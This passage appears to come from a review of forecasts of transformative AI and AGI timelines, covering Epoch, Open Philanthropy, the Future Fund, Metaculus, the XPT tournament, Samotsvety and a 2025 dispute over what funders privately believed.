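| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
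| Biological anchors | The cost of enough computation for training | 2031 | 2052 | 78% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Time and effort without success | 2044 | After 2100 | 20% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | The gaps between past jumps in economic growth | 2042 | After 2100 | 21% | 0.16 |
| Insights | The rate of major discoveries since 1945 | 2060 | After 3000 | 15% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a human brain | 2047 | 2064 | 88% | 0.03 |
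| Weighted average | | 2032 | 2089 | 54% | |

The average reaches 50% in 2089 because half of the weight is on a model with a median of 2052 and nearly all the rest is on models in which AI has about a 20% chance of arriving this century. None of the models has a median near 2089. The date is also sensitive to the weights, because the average rises by only four percentage points between 2089 and 2100. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.42 and semi-informative priors 0.50, which makes the average only about 46% in 2100. Another gave them 0.83 and 0.08, which makes it about 68%.

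The 10% date of 2032 is much more robust, at least as long as the biological anchors model keeps a large weight, because most of the early probability comes from it.

Epoch also combined five judgement-based forecasts, including the 2022 AI Impacts survey and Cotra's revised estimates. Their weighted median was 2045, which is 44 years earlier than the models' median. Epoch used a different formula for this group, the geometric mean of odds, but that explains little of the gap. Applying the same formula to the models gives about a 24% chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with 27% in Epoch's average of the models and 57% for the judgement-based forecasts.

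Epoch's explanation is that forecasters paid more attention to recent progress in machine learning than to historical base rates. That is plausible, but the five forecasts were not independent. Cotra's came from her own model, which Karnofsky had also relied on. The heaviest weight (0.40) went to Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters. Epoch replaced their original figures with much earlier dates after publishing the review, so the median of 2045 does not purely reflect views from before ChatGPT.

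### Open Philanthropy's statement of 2016

In May 2016, before its staff had built any of these models, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's estimate that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Davidson later focused on 2036 so that readers could compare his result with this estimate.

Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1%. He did not give a median date. In a companion post he wrote that TAI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away.

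The most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll had given a median of 2024 for a 10% chance, but Karnofsky gave such surveys little weight because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long discussions with three friends who were early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Together with three others, they listed the main unsolved problems in AI. The list was not obviously long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's own estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

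Karnofsky acknowledged that these researchers were not a representative sample and that outsiders could not check unrecorded conversations. His statement is therefore better evidence of what persuaded Open Philanthropy than of when TAI would arrive. But he explained what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems or lower odds from the researchers.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, later pointed out that the post devoted 8,500 words to justifying even this modest figure. She recalled that in those years it was bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive in the first half of the century.

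### Karnofsky's forecast of 2021

Five years later, Karnofsky could draw on published reports. In *AI Timelines*, he gave TAI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These are the figures for AI from the table in which he summarised the evidence.

| Source | By 2036 | Middle of the century | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% by 2060 | About 70% |
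| Biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky | More than 10% | About 50% by 2060 | About two thirds |

The sources define the event differently, but Karnofsky argued that each definition describes AI at least as capable as PASTA, his term for AI that can automate science, so the sources' probabilities should, if anything, be too low for PASTA. For the survey, he used the question about tasks, and noted that a minority of respondents, who were asked similar questions, gave much later dates.

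Karnofsky's estimates for 2060 and 2100 are close to those of the survey and biological anchors, and far above Davidson's prior. His minimum of 10% for 2036 is only slightly above Davidson's 8%. Raising 8% to 10% requires evidence only 1.3 times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not, while raising Davidson's 20% for 2100 to Karnofsky's two thirds requires evidence eight times as likely if TAI arrives by then as if it does not. Someone who rejected both the survey and the biological anchors would therefore have to reject Karnofsky's median, but could nearly accept his minimum for 2036.

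In 2022 a team in a red-teaming challenge, an exercise in looking for faults, examined the essay. They agreed that Karnofsky had read his sources correctly and found his forecast reasonable. But they criticized him for not explaining how much weight he gave each source, for defining TAI too loosely for exact comparisons, and for taking six of the nine pieces in his table from Open Philanthropy, where he was co-chief executive. They also pointed out how unsure Cotra was about her own figure for 2036 (she thought anything from about 2% to 45% might be defensible), but noted that Karnofsky had acknowledged this uncertainty.

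The team's numerical check supported Karnofsky's forecast less strongly than their verdict did. They fitted curves to the sources' figures for 2036 and 2100, and these curves gave between 11% and 42% by 2060, all below Karnofsky's 50%. The curves were probably too low for 2060, because the survey's curve gave 41%, although the team had read 49% from the survey's own chart. The exercise therefore supports his forecasts for 2036 and 2100 but does not really test the one for 2060.

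Epoch AI fitted a curve to only two of Karnofsky's figures, those for 2060 and 2100. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2024 and a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch warned that the curve probably misrepresented his beliefs, so quoting these numbers as his could mislead readers.

Karnofsky also addressed the broader objection that such forecasts came from a small, like-minded group who might be flattering themselves about their place in history. He agreed that the group was too small and insular, but he thought waiting for a consensus would be a mistake, because no field of experts on the question existed and building one could take decades. Economists, machine-learning researchers and other specialists had reviewed most of the reports, and he thought they had not shown that the reports contradicted any established consensus. Such reviews can catch errors within each specialism, but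 they are a weaker check on the overall forecast, which combines several specialisms and rests on Karnofsky's judgement.

### The Future Fund's odds and prizes

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, the Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered money for arguments that would change its forecasts of AGI. It put the chance of AGI at 20% by January 2043 and 60% by January 2100. These were the personal estimates of Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, and did not necessarily represent the whole team's views.

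Under this definition, AGI would arrive when AI could do any human job, including running whole companies, for $25 an hour or less, or when it had transformed the world to a comparable degree.

The fund did not publish a median, but interpolating between its two published points gives a rough estimate. On a straight line, the probability rises by 0.7 percentage points a year and reaches 50% late in 2085. In Beckstead's forecast, however, AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a year at the start of the period as in one at the end of the century. A curve with that shape and a total of 60% by 2100 gives almost exactly his 20% by 2043 and reaches 50% in about 2082.

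Beckstead's reasons overlapped heavily with Open Philanthropy's work. He cited Davidson's prior as a natural starting point. He was very unsure how much computation AGI would need, so he spread his probability evenly (on a logarithmic scale) from the amount a brain uses to somewhat less than evolution's total. Cotra started from a similar range, but her median was about thirty years earlier. Beckstead expected growth in hardware and other inputs to slow after a few decades, and gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never. His forecast is not an independent check on the Open Philanthropy reports because he had read them, but it shows how widely two people who had read them could disagree.

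The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its probability for 2043 down to 10% or up to 45%, or its probability for 2100 down to 30%. It offered $1.5 million for one that moved the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75%. A panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, would check whether the judges had overlooked a deserving entry. In November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid, so the contest did not show whether prize money could change a funder's mind. Open Philanthropy held its own essay contest in 2023.

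### Why a funder may act on the 10% date

Beckstead's forecast had a median in the 2080s, yet the fund called AI one of its top priorities. The curve that matches his description reaches 10% in about 2032, close to the 10% date in Cotra's model and slightly before the date in Open Philanthropy's 2016 statement. Funders with very different medians could therefore agree on how soon they might need to be ready.

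Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that funders should treat something that might happen within 20 years as urgent, because philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, especially when it helps a new field grow. A funder should judge a grant by its expected value, which is its benefit in each possible future, weighted by the chance of that future. Suppose a grant would do 50 times as much good as the best alternative if TAI arrived within 20 years, and none otherwise. With a 10% chance of TAI in that time, the grant would do five times as much good on average as the alternative, whether the median forecast for TAI was 2045 or 2085.

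Present research is also most likely to be useful if TAI arrives early. Karnofsky had once thought that AI in the distant future would be too different from current systems for safety work to carry over. That objection is much weaker if TAI arrives within 20 years, because researchers would have less time to replace current methods.

A critic could object that stakes this large would justify spending on almost any small chance. Karnofsky took this objection seriously and had himself argued against such reasoning. He defended the 10% as the result of a year of investigation that could have produced a lower number, not just a reluctance to rule something out. By comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. This answers the charge of inventing a probability well, but the argument still needs the grants to do some good,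 which in 2016 he considered the hardest part of the case.

The Future Fund's prizes also focused on early dates. The largest prizes for changing the fund's forecast of when AGI would arrive all concerned 2043, and it offered nothing for raising its estimated probability of AGI by 2100. A drop in that probability from 60% to 30% would still have mattered, because it would have made the whole cause less important.

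The rest of the curve affects how fast a funder should spend. If the median is 2045, money held back for thirty years will more likely than not be spent too late. If the median is 2085, a funder can spend part of its money preparing for transformative AI to arrive early and save the rest for later decades, when people may understand the risks better.

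## What forecasting platforms and superforecasters expected

By the autumn of 2022, several groups of practised forecasters had forecast when advanced AI would arrive. On the public platform Metaculus, the median forecasts were 2028 for a modest version of AGI and 2040 for a harder one. Superforecasters in a large tournament gave a median of 2060 for a version roughly between those two in difficulty. The Samotsvety team put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%.

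### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus opened both of its main AGI questions in 2020. One asks when a "weakly general" system will become publicly known. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four tasks it must do, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize.
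- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge of the world.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

One system has to do all four, and it must be unified enough to explain, for example, how it solved an exam problem, so developers can't meet the criteria by bundling four specialised programs.

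The other question concerns a "general" system, and its criteria, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, are much harder to meet. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio, and ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. It also needs general robotic skills, such as assembling a model car from instructions. It must also answer questions across many fields of expertise and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

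Each forecaster enters a probability curve over dates, and Metaculus combines the curves into a community forecast that gives more weight to recent entries. A rule of thumb among its users is that about √n new predictions can substantially shift the forecast on a question with n forecasters, which is about 17 predictions for a question with 300 forecasters.

### How the Metaculus dates moved

*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported on 12 April that Metaculus's median forecast for "the first AGI" had moved six years earlier, to 2036. The forecast came from the question about "weakly general" AI, although the headline did not say so. One reader replied that the question's four tasks were already almost solved and that a system able to do them could not automate all human work.

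The forecast date kept getting earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) put it at 2033. Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, asked what dates people who were alarmed had in mind, and a reply on 20 April quoted the median, 25% and 75% dates for both questions. The table lists these figures with earlier and later ones.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
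| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early April 2022 | About 2042 | – |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 (quartiles 2026 and 2044) | 2045 (quartiles 2032 and 2067) |
| 11 October 2022 | – | 2039 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |

The median forecast for weakly general AI moved about ten years earlier in April 2022, shortly after three announcements. At the end of March, DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers had been training large models inefficiently. In the first week of April, Google announced the language model PaLM, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, found it strange that these releases had halved the expected time remaining, when the previous decade had seen four or five advances he thought were just as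 exciting.

He suggested that an essay by Yudkowsky might also have contributed. In early April, Yudkowsky had announced on LessWrong, an online forum read by many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus, that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. The essay contained no new argument about dates, but it alarmed many readers. The number of forecasters on the question also rose from 284 to 354 in a month, according to comments on Leong's post, with about 60 of the new forecasters arriving within a few days. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, the newcomers could have moved the median a long way even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind. The published medians don't show how much of the fall came from newcomers and how much from existing forecasters.

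The median forecast for weakly general AI moved another four years earlier between 20 April and the end of October. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. A team in the superforecasters' tournament later mentioned Gato among the models that had surprised the Metaculus community.

For the general question, the same team wrote that the median had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", to 2042. It was 2045 in late April, so much of the drop had probably happened by then. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* thought that Metaculus dates had changed direction in December 2021, before any of the famous releases of 2022, and could not find an event to explain it. The timing of the releases therefore fits the sharp drop in April better than the whole trend.

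The size of the shift also depends heavily on the starting point. Measured from October 2021, the weakly general median moved 19 years earlier in about a year. Measured from August 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, it moved only four years earlier, because forecasters had pushed it back for most of the time in between. One reader wondered whether they had done so because there was no GPT-4 yet. These swings suggest that the community reacted strongly to recent news or the lack of it, which is a reason not to treat any one month's median as a settled view.

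The distributions around the medians were also very wide. According to Epoch AI, the forecast for the general question on 11 October 2022, when it had 314 forecasters, was a 10% chance by 2025, 29% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 90% by 2193. Epoch estimated some of these values by fitting a curve, so the distant dates are approximate.

### How the tournament worked

Metaculus can score its users once a question resolves, but somebody who forecasts an event in 2100 will probably never receive a score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that this slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments poorly suited to extreme, distant risks. Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, then helped to run a different kind of contest. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament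 (XPT) lasted from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, including 32 on AI. The other experts studied nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. (Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the totals for superforecasters and experts the other way round.)

Karger described the procedure in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words.

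The organisers set aside money to reward accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For more distant questions, they used "reciprocal scoring", which pays people for correctly predicting what another group of skilled forecasters or experts will say. Participants could also win prizes for comments and explanations that their teammates found useful.

Karger and his co-workers had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. They paid 500 people for accuracy and another 500 for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave the rest no incentive. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. This supports the method for short-range questions but cannot show that it works for AGI. If superforecasters share a mistaken view about AI, reciprocal scoring rewards people for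 predicting that view.

It is also unclear how much the payments influenced the tournament's published dates. Hadshar describes these dates as the first incentivised forecasts of AI timelines from superforecasters. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, for the long-run questions about existential risk, the main report concentrated on participants' own stated beliefs, for which they were not paid.

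### What the tournament found about AGI

On one question, forecasters estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. Relying on his judgment avoided a long list of criteria, but forecasters had to predict his standards as well as the technology.

Another question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across diverse fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours or less. Most of these criteria came from Metaculus's general question, but the video game from the weakly general question replaced the robotic skills.

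The figures are each group's median answers. The range after each date for advanced AI runs from the median 5% date to the median 95% date, so it shows how unsure a typical participant was rather than how much participants disagreed.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
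| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

About 30 superforecasters answered each question. Only five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom, and only nine gave dates for advanced AI, so a few different respondents could easily have changed the experts' figures.

Drawing a straight line between the superforecasters' probabilities for 2050 and 2100 gives a 50% chance of Bostrom's affirmation in about 2077, 17 years after their median for advanced AI. They evidently expected him to apply a stricter standard than the four tests used to define advanced AI.

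Teams that expected early dates cited the latest language models, Cotra's revised forecast, and the shift in Metaculus forecasts. They also argued that larger models might keep improving without new ideas. Teams that expected later dates cited 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI, doubted that developers could keep increasing their spending, and noted that no training data existed for much of what people do. Some thought that getting one system to do all four tasks would be much harder than doing each separately. Others doubted that anyone would bother to teach a leading system an old video game. One forecaster gave "never" as the latest plausible outcome because they thought humanity had more than a 5% chance of going extinct first.

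The debate did little to bring superforecasters and AI experts together, and their forecasts for advanced AI finished 14 years apart. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median dates became more alike during the tournament, with the standard deviation falling by 38%, while the standard deviation among AI experts rose by 35%. On the question about Bostrom, the spread fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among AI experts, but there were only five experts, so one person could have caused the increase.

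*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the AI experts or the superforecasters. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, which narrowed the gap somewhat but still left an eightfold difference. Karger thought the format might have been partly to blame, since people argued in writing on a website and nobody guided them towards the main source of their disagreement.

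A follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023 found much lower odds. The median superforecaster put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, and the median expert put it at 25%. AGI here meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree. The corresponding figures for TAI, defined as growth in world output of more than 15% in a single year, were 3.8% and 16%. ChatGPT came out while the survey was open, but it evidently did not make most superforecasters expect AGI soon.

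The survey did not reward accuracy or involve teamwork, and some of its answers conflict. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.75% that such growth would happen by 2070, but 3% by 2100. If every respondent had been consistent, the later date could not have had the lower median. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arising by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. These conflicts suggest that many participants worked out a new probability for each question rather than having a firm one in mind.

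### Samotsvety's forecast

Samotsvety published its forecast in September 2022, partly because the FTX Foundation, which ran the Future Fund, had asked for one. The team had begun by forecasting together on the platform INFER, then recruited people with strong records, mostly from another platform, Good Judgment Open. Several were also superforecasters.

Eleven members answered. The team used the foundation's definition of AGI, which is close to the one in the tournament's follow-up survey. The team combined the answers by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine.

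| | Combined forecast | Range across members | Members new to effective altruism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 77% |

The last column covers the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining the team. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and many of its members worry about AI. These five gave slightly lower odds of AGI in the next 20 years and slightly higher odds by 2100. This suggests that the group's high odds do not come only from that movement, though five people are too few to be sure.

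Samotsvety did not give a median date, but interpolating between its combined figures puts the median somewhere in the 2060s. Its members disagreed widely. The most confident member's odds for the next 20 years were 21 times those of the least confident. The headline figure of 32% does not reflect this gap because the method discards the highest and lowest answers.

The Future Fund's estimate for almost the same deadline was 20%, so a team with a record of accurate forecasts thought early AGI was considerably more likely than the fund did. The team's estimate is harder to learn from than the tournament's forecasts because the team did not publish its members' reasons.

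### Why skilled forecasters ended decades apart

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Metaculus users' dates for weakly general and general AI were 12 years apart. The tournament's superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, but gave full substitution for human labour only a 13% chance by 2070. Metaculus dates are also hard to compare with forecasts of TAI, because Metaculus defines its milestones by a set of tests, while TAI is defined by a change in the world economy.

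However, differences in definition do not explain why superforecasters expected advanced AI 20 years later than Metaculus users expected general AI, because the tournament's criteria were probably easier to meet. The video game was an extra requirement, but Metaculus users thought a system that met it could arrive by 2028. One tournament team noticed the discrepancy and concluded that Metaculus users were underestimating how hard it would be for one system to do several different tasks.

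Samotsvety's forecast and the follow-up survey are even easier to compare, since both used nearly the same definition of AGI. Linear interpolation between Samotsvety's two figures gives about a 52% chance of AGI by 2070, four times the superforecasters' 13%. The groups combined their answers in different ways, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so most of it must come from different beliefs about AI.

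Knowledge of the subject may explain part of the difference. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and expected rapid progress. He reported that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many superforecasters suspected recent advances were just another round of hype. The organisers had also spread the discussion over 59 questions, which left little time for each. Samotsvety's members, by contrast, had spent several weekly meetings on a long report about the risk from power-seeking AI, and about five of them had some expertise in AI.

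But more knowledge may not lead to earlier dates. Another participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, agreed that the debate had been shallow but complained that the people worried about AI were the ones with only a superficial grasp of machine learning. The tournament's groups also made similar forecasts of how AI would perform on three standard tests by 2030, so they disagreed less about near-term progress than about whether high scores on such tests indicate general intelligence.

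Self-selection may also have affected the results. Three superforecasters told Karger they did not want to join because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks, so the most dismissive superforecasters may be missing. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away to spend the time reducing the risks. The organisers advertised for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum in the post *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end.

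Samotsvety recruited some of its members through social connections and acknowledged that this had brought in more people from effective altruism. The member who collected its forecasts trusted them more than a superforecaster average. He gave Metaculus little weight because its users have an incentive to make quick forecasts on many questions, and he guessed that fewer than a fifth of those forecasting AI on the site had studied the subject as much as his own team. His concern is reasonable, but people who have discussed the same report section by section may also come to share its errors.

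Neither superforecasters nor experts have a long-range record that could settle which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as who would win an election, most of which resolved within a year or two. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review by the organisation behind the tournament, found the two groups almost equally accurate on the questions that had resolved, although both had underestimated some advances in AI. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate on those questions, it would not necessarily be better at predicting when AGI will arrive. Karger found that participants with very different views of AI risk had made similar short-range forecasts, so scoring those forecasts does little to show whose view is right.

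The question of whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists will provide a further test, but it can be decisive only if he does. The AI experts gave that outcome a 9% probability and the superforecasters 1%. If he does not, the 99% and 91% that the two groups gave the opposite outcome will be too close to show which understood AI better.

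## Private estimates and the dispute over what funders believed

Several people close to the AI safety funders later said that private estimates in this period put transformative AI much earlier than the forecasts published in surveys, tournaments and reports. The evidence consists of one set of probability curves from 2017, a public thread from 2020 and many recollections. Much of it emerged in December 2025, during an argument about what Open Philanthropy had believed.

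### An exercise at Oxford in 2017

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), directed by Nick Bostrom, was an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked well-known staff there to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord, whose own date was 2034, disclosed the dates in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

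The middle date, 2034, was 17 years away. Machine-learning researchers surveyed a year earlier had put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away. The two late answers raise the mean of the eight to about 2041. Ord called the middle date robust, and it is fairly stable. Two more colleagues with very late dates would have moved it by only half a year, though four would have moved it by about ten years.

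Ord read the dates from curves that people had drawn at the time, which makes them better evidence than a recollection. But he released only the medians, so outsiders can't see how unsure each person was, and he did not say how the exercise defined AGI. Bostrom did not take part. Ord mentioned the exercise to rebut a criticism, and remarked that the dates had held up well. Someone with similar records showing dates in the 2070s would have had less reason to mention them. The exercise shows that several prominent Oxford researchers expected AGI early, but it provides little evidence of how common that view was elsewhere.

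The curves may also show people at their most alarmed, because they were drawn during what William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered as a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had alarmed people, and a couple of leading safety researchers had begun to argue that AGI was five years away. MacAskill also recalled that Ord's median had been 15 years, which is one of the few memories that can be compared with a written record, and it was only two years off the figure in Ord's records.

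### The LessWrong thread of 2020

In August 2020, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-3, *Forecasting thread AI timelines* invited LessWrong readers to post probability distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive. *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, a review by one of the organisers, reports that fourteen people did. The organisers did not define AGI, and participants chose their own interpretations. A mixture of the forecasts, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047.

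The table shows some of the original forecasts. Ben Pace, one of the organisers, gave probabilities for ranges of years, so his median is interpolated.

| Participant | Median | Other parts of the distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2035 | 39% before 2030 |
| Ethan Perez | 2046 | 25% chance that existing methods would be enough, probably by 2037 |
| Unnamed | 2046 | Quartiles 2033 and 2075 |
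| Ben Pace | About 2054 | 20% by 2035, 15% after 2100 |
| Unnamed, forecasting radical economic or scientific progress | 2079 | 5% by 2029, 25% by 2049 |
| Mati Roy | Never | 5% by 2040, 52% never |

Tim Dettmers, who worked on training very large language models, gave an even stranger curve. He thought ordinary computers would hit physical limits long before they matched a brain. He therefore put all his probability for this century around 2035 to 2037, when quantum computers might become powerful enough, and the rest after 2100.

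Even on one forum that took AI risk seriously, fourteen readers gave median estimates ranging from 2035 to never. Their answers do not show that people in this community privately shared an early date.

Kokotajlo gave the AI methods of 2020 a 30% chance of leading to AGI and Perez gave them 25%, but their median dates for its arrival were eleven years apart. The difference came mostly from what they expected if those methods failed. Perez spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the century, whereas Kokotajlo thought other routes might succeed fairly soon.

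Another participant used the rule of thumb that something has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has, which works almost exactly like Laplace's formula. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of another t years without it is 64/(64 + t), which gives a median of 2084 and quartiles of about 2041 and 2212. One reader objected that the rule makes AGI more likely in the next five years than in any later five-year period, although the systems of 2020 were plainly not close to AGI. Another suggested counting researchers' working years instead, much as Davidson later counted research effort, which would give a much earlier date.

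Participants also tried to bet on their disagreement. Samuel Dylan Martin gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 39%. A reader proposed that Martin pay $78 if it arrived by then and Kokotajlo pay $22 if it did not, which would give each an expected profit of $17 by his own estimate. Martin accepted, but Kokotajlo pointed out that if he won, he would either be dead or have little use for money. Bets are a standard test of whether people believe what they say, but they work poorly for an event that could make the winnings worthless.

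Several forecasters later changed their minds. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2030 within about a year. The participant who had said 2079 moved to about 2060, partly because very large investments in AI had come to seem plausible. Roy, who had thought AGI would probably never arrive, later gave a distribution with a median around 2050. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, who was forecasting TAI, updated his median to roughly 2045 and noticed that it had been about 2040 in 2019, before he read Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy. He also gave other reasons for the later date, such as regulation.

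The thread's forecasts are dated and show whole distributions, so they are easier to check than anything else in this part of the record. But they are a poor sample, because participants volunteered, could see one another's answers and sometimes built on them. Votes determined each forecast's weight in the mixture, and voters may have favored good explanations more than good forecasts. A reader later compared the mixture with Karnofsky's published odds. The mixture put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 30%, while Karnofsky had put the chance of TAI by then at more than 10%. The mixture's median was 13 years earlier than his.

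### What Yudkowsky alleged

In a post of 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky set out an accusation he had been making in private and asked insiders to refute it. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists at Oxford in particular, had been badly wrong about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. In his account, these views determined funding decisions, and the people who held them promoted them over better ones.

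Yudkowsky's main example on dates was Cotra's 2020 report, whose median forecast was 30 years away. He remembered that senior people who disagreed with it mostly favoured later dates. On risk, he cited a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the danger from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these two reports were representative, and that funding decisions about MIRI, his research institute, would rest on roughly the same views.

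Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw that people with earlier dates had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such dates. Internal debates and forum posts by mid-level employees would not count, because an organisation can tolerate dissent without letting it direct any money. A published 10% chance of AGI by 2036 would not count either. He compared that to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down as early as next week, while others are calling passengers to the lifeboats.

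Only views from before ChatGPT would count. In a later reply, Yudkowsky explained that its release had changed which opinions lowered people's status, so what the funder believed afterwards did not show how it had formed its earlier beliefs.

The accusation combines a claim about what staff thought most likely with a claim about which possibilities their grants addressed. The first can be true without the second, since a funder may act on the date by which it sees a 10% chance of transformative AI rather than on its median date. Yudkowsky has good evidence for the first claim, but the second is much harder to establish.

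### What the documents show

Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that his 2021 essay was the best public account of what he had thought then and for several years before. In it he put the chance of TAI by 2060 at 50%. That date was 39 years away and later than Cotra's 50% date, which supports Yudkowsky's memory that senior people leaned towards later dates. But Karnofsky also wrote that he could sympathise with someone who put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 40% to 50%, so he did not treat early dates as unreasonable.

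Cotra's published and private views seem to have been much the same. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the report's figures had been roughly close to her overall view in 2020, although her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot". The same post gave a revised median of 2040, so not everyone at Open Philanthropy still had a 30-year median just before ChatGPT. The post does not meet Yudkowsky's test, because a forum post by an employee does not show who controlled the money.

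Karnofsky's 2016 statement is a better source on that point. It gave TAI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who replied at length to Yudkowsky, pointed out that Karnofsky had called this belief an important reason for giving the cause such high priority. Without it, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a less prominent one. The statement, made more than six years before ChatGPT, ties the scale of the funding to the possibility that TAI would arrive early. However, it describes a plan and doesn't show which grants followed.

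Another commenter cited a 2017 report on existential risk that FHI had helped to produce for Finland's foreign ministry. The report repeated the result of Müller and Bostrom's poll, which put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%. People at Oxford had therefore given a government an earlier date, but they were quoting the poll rather than making their own forecast, and the report has no bearing on Open Philanthropy's grants.

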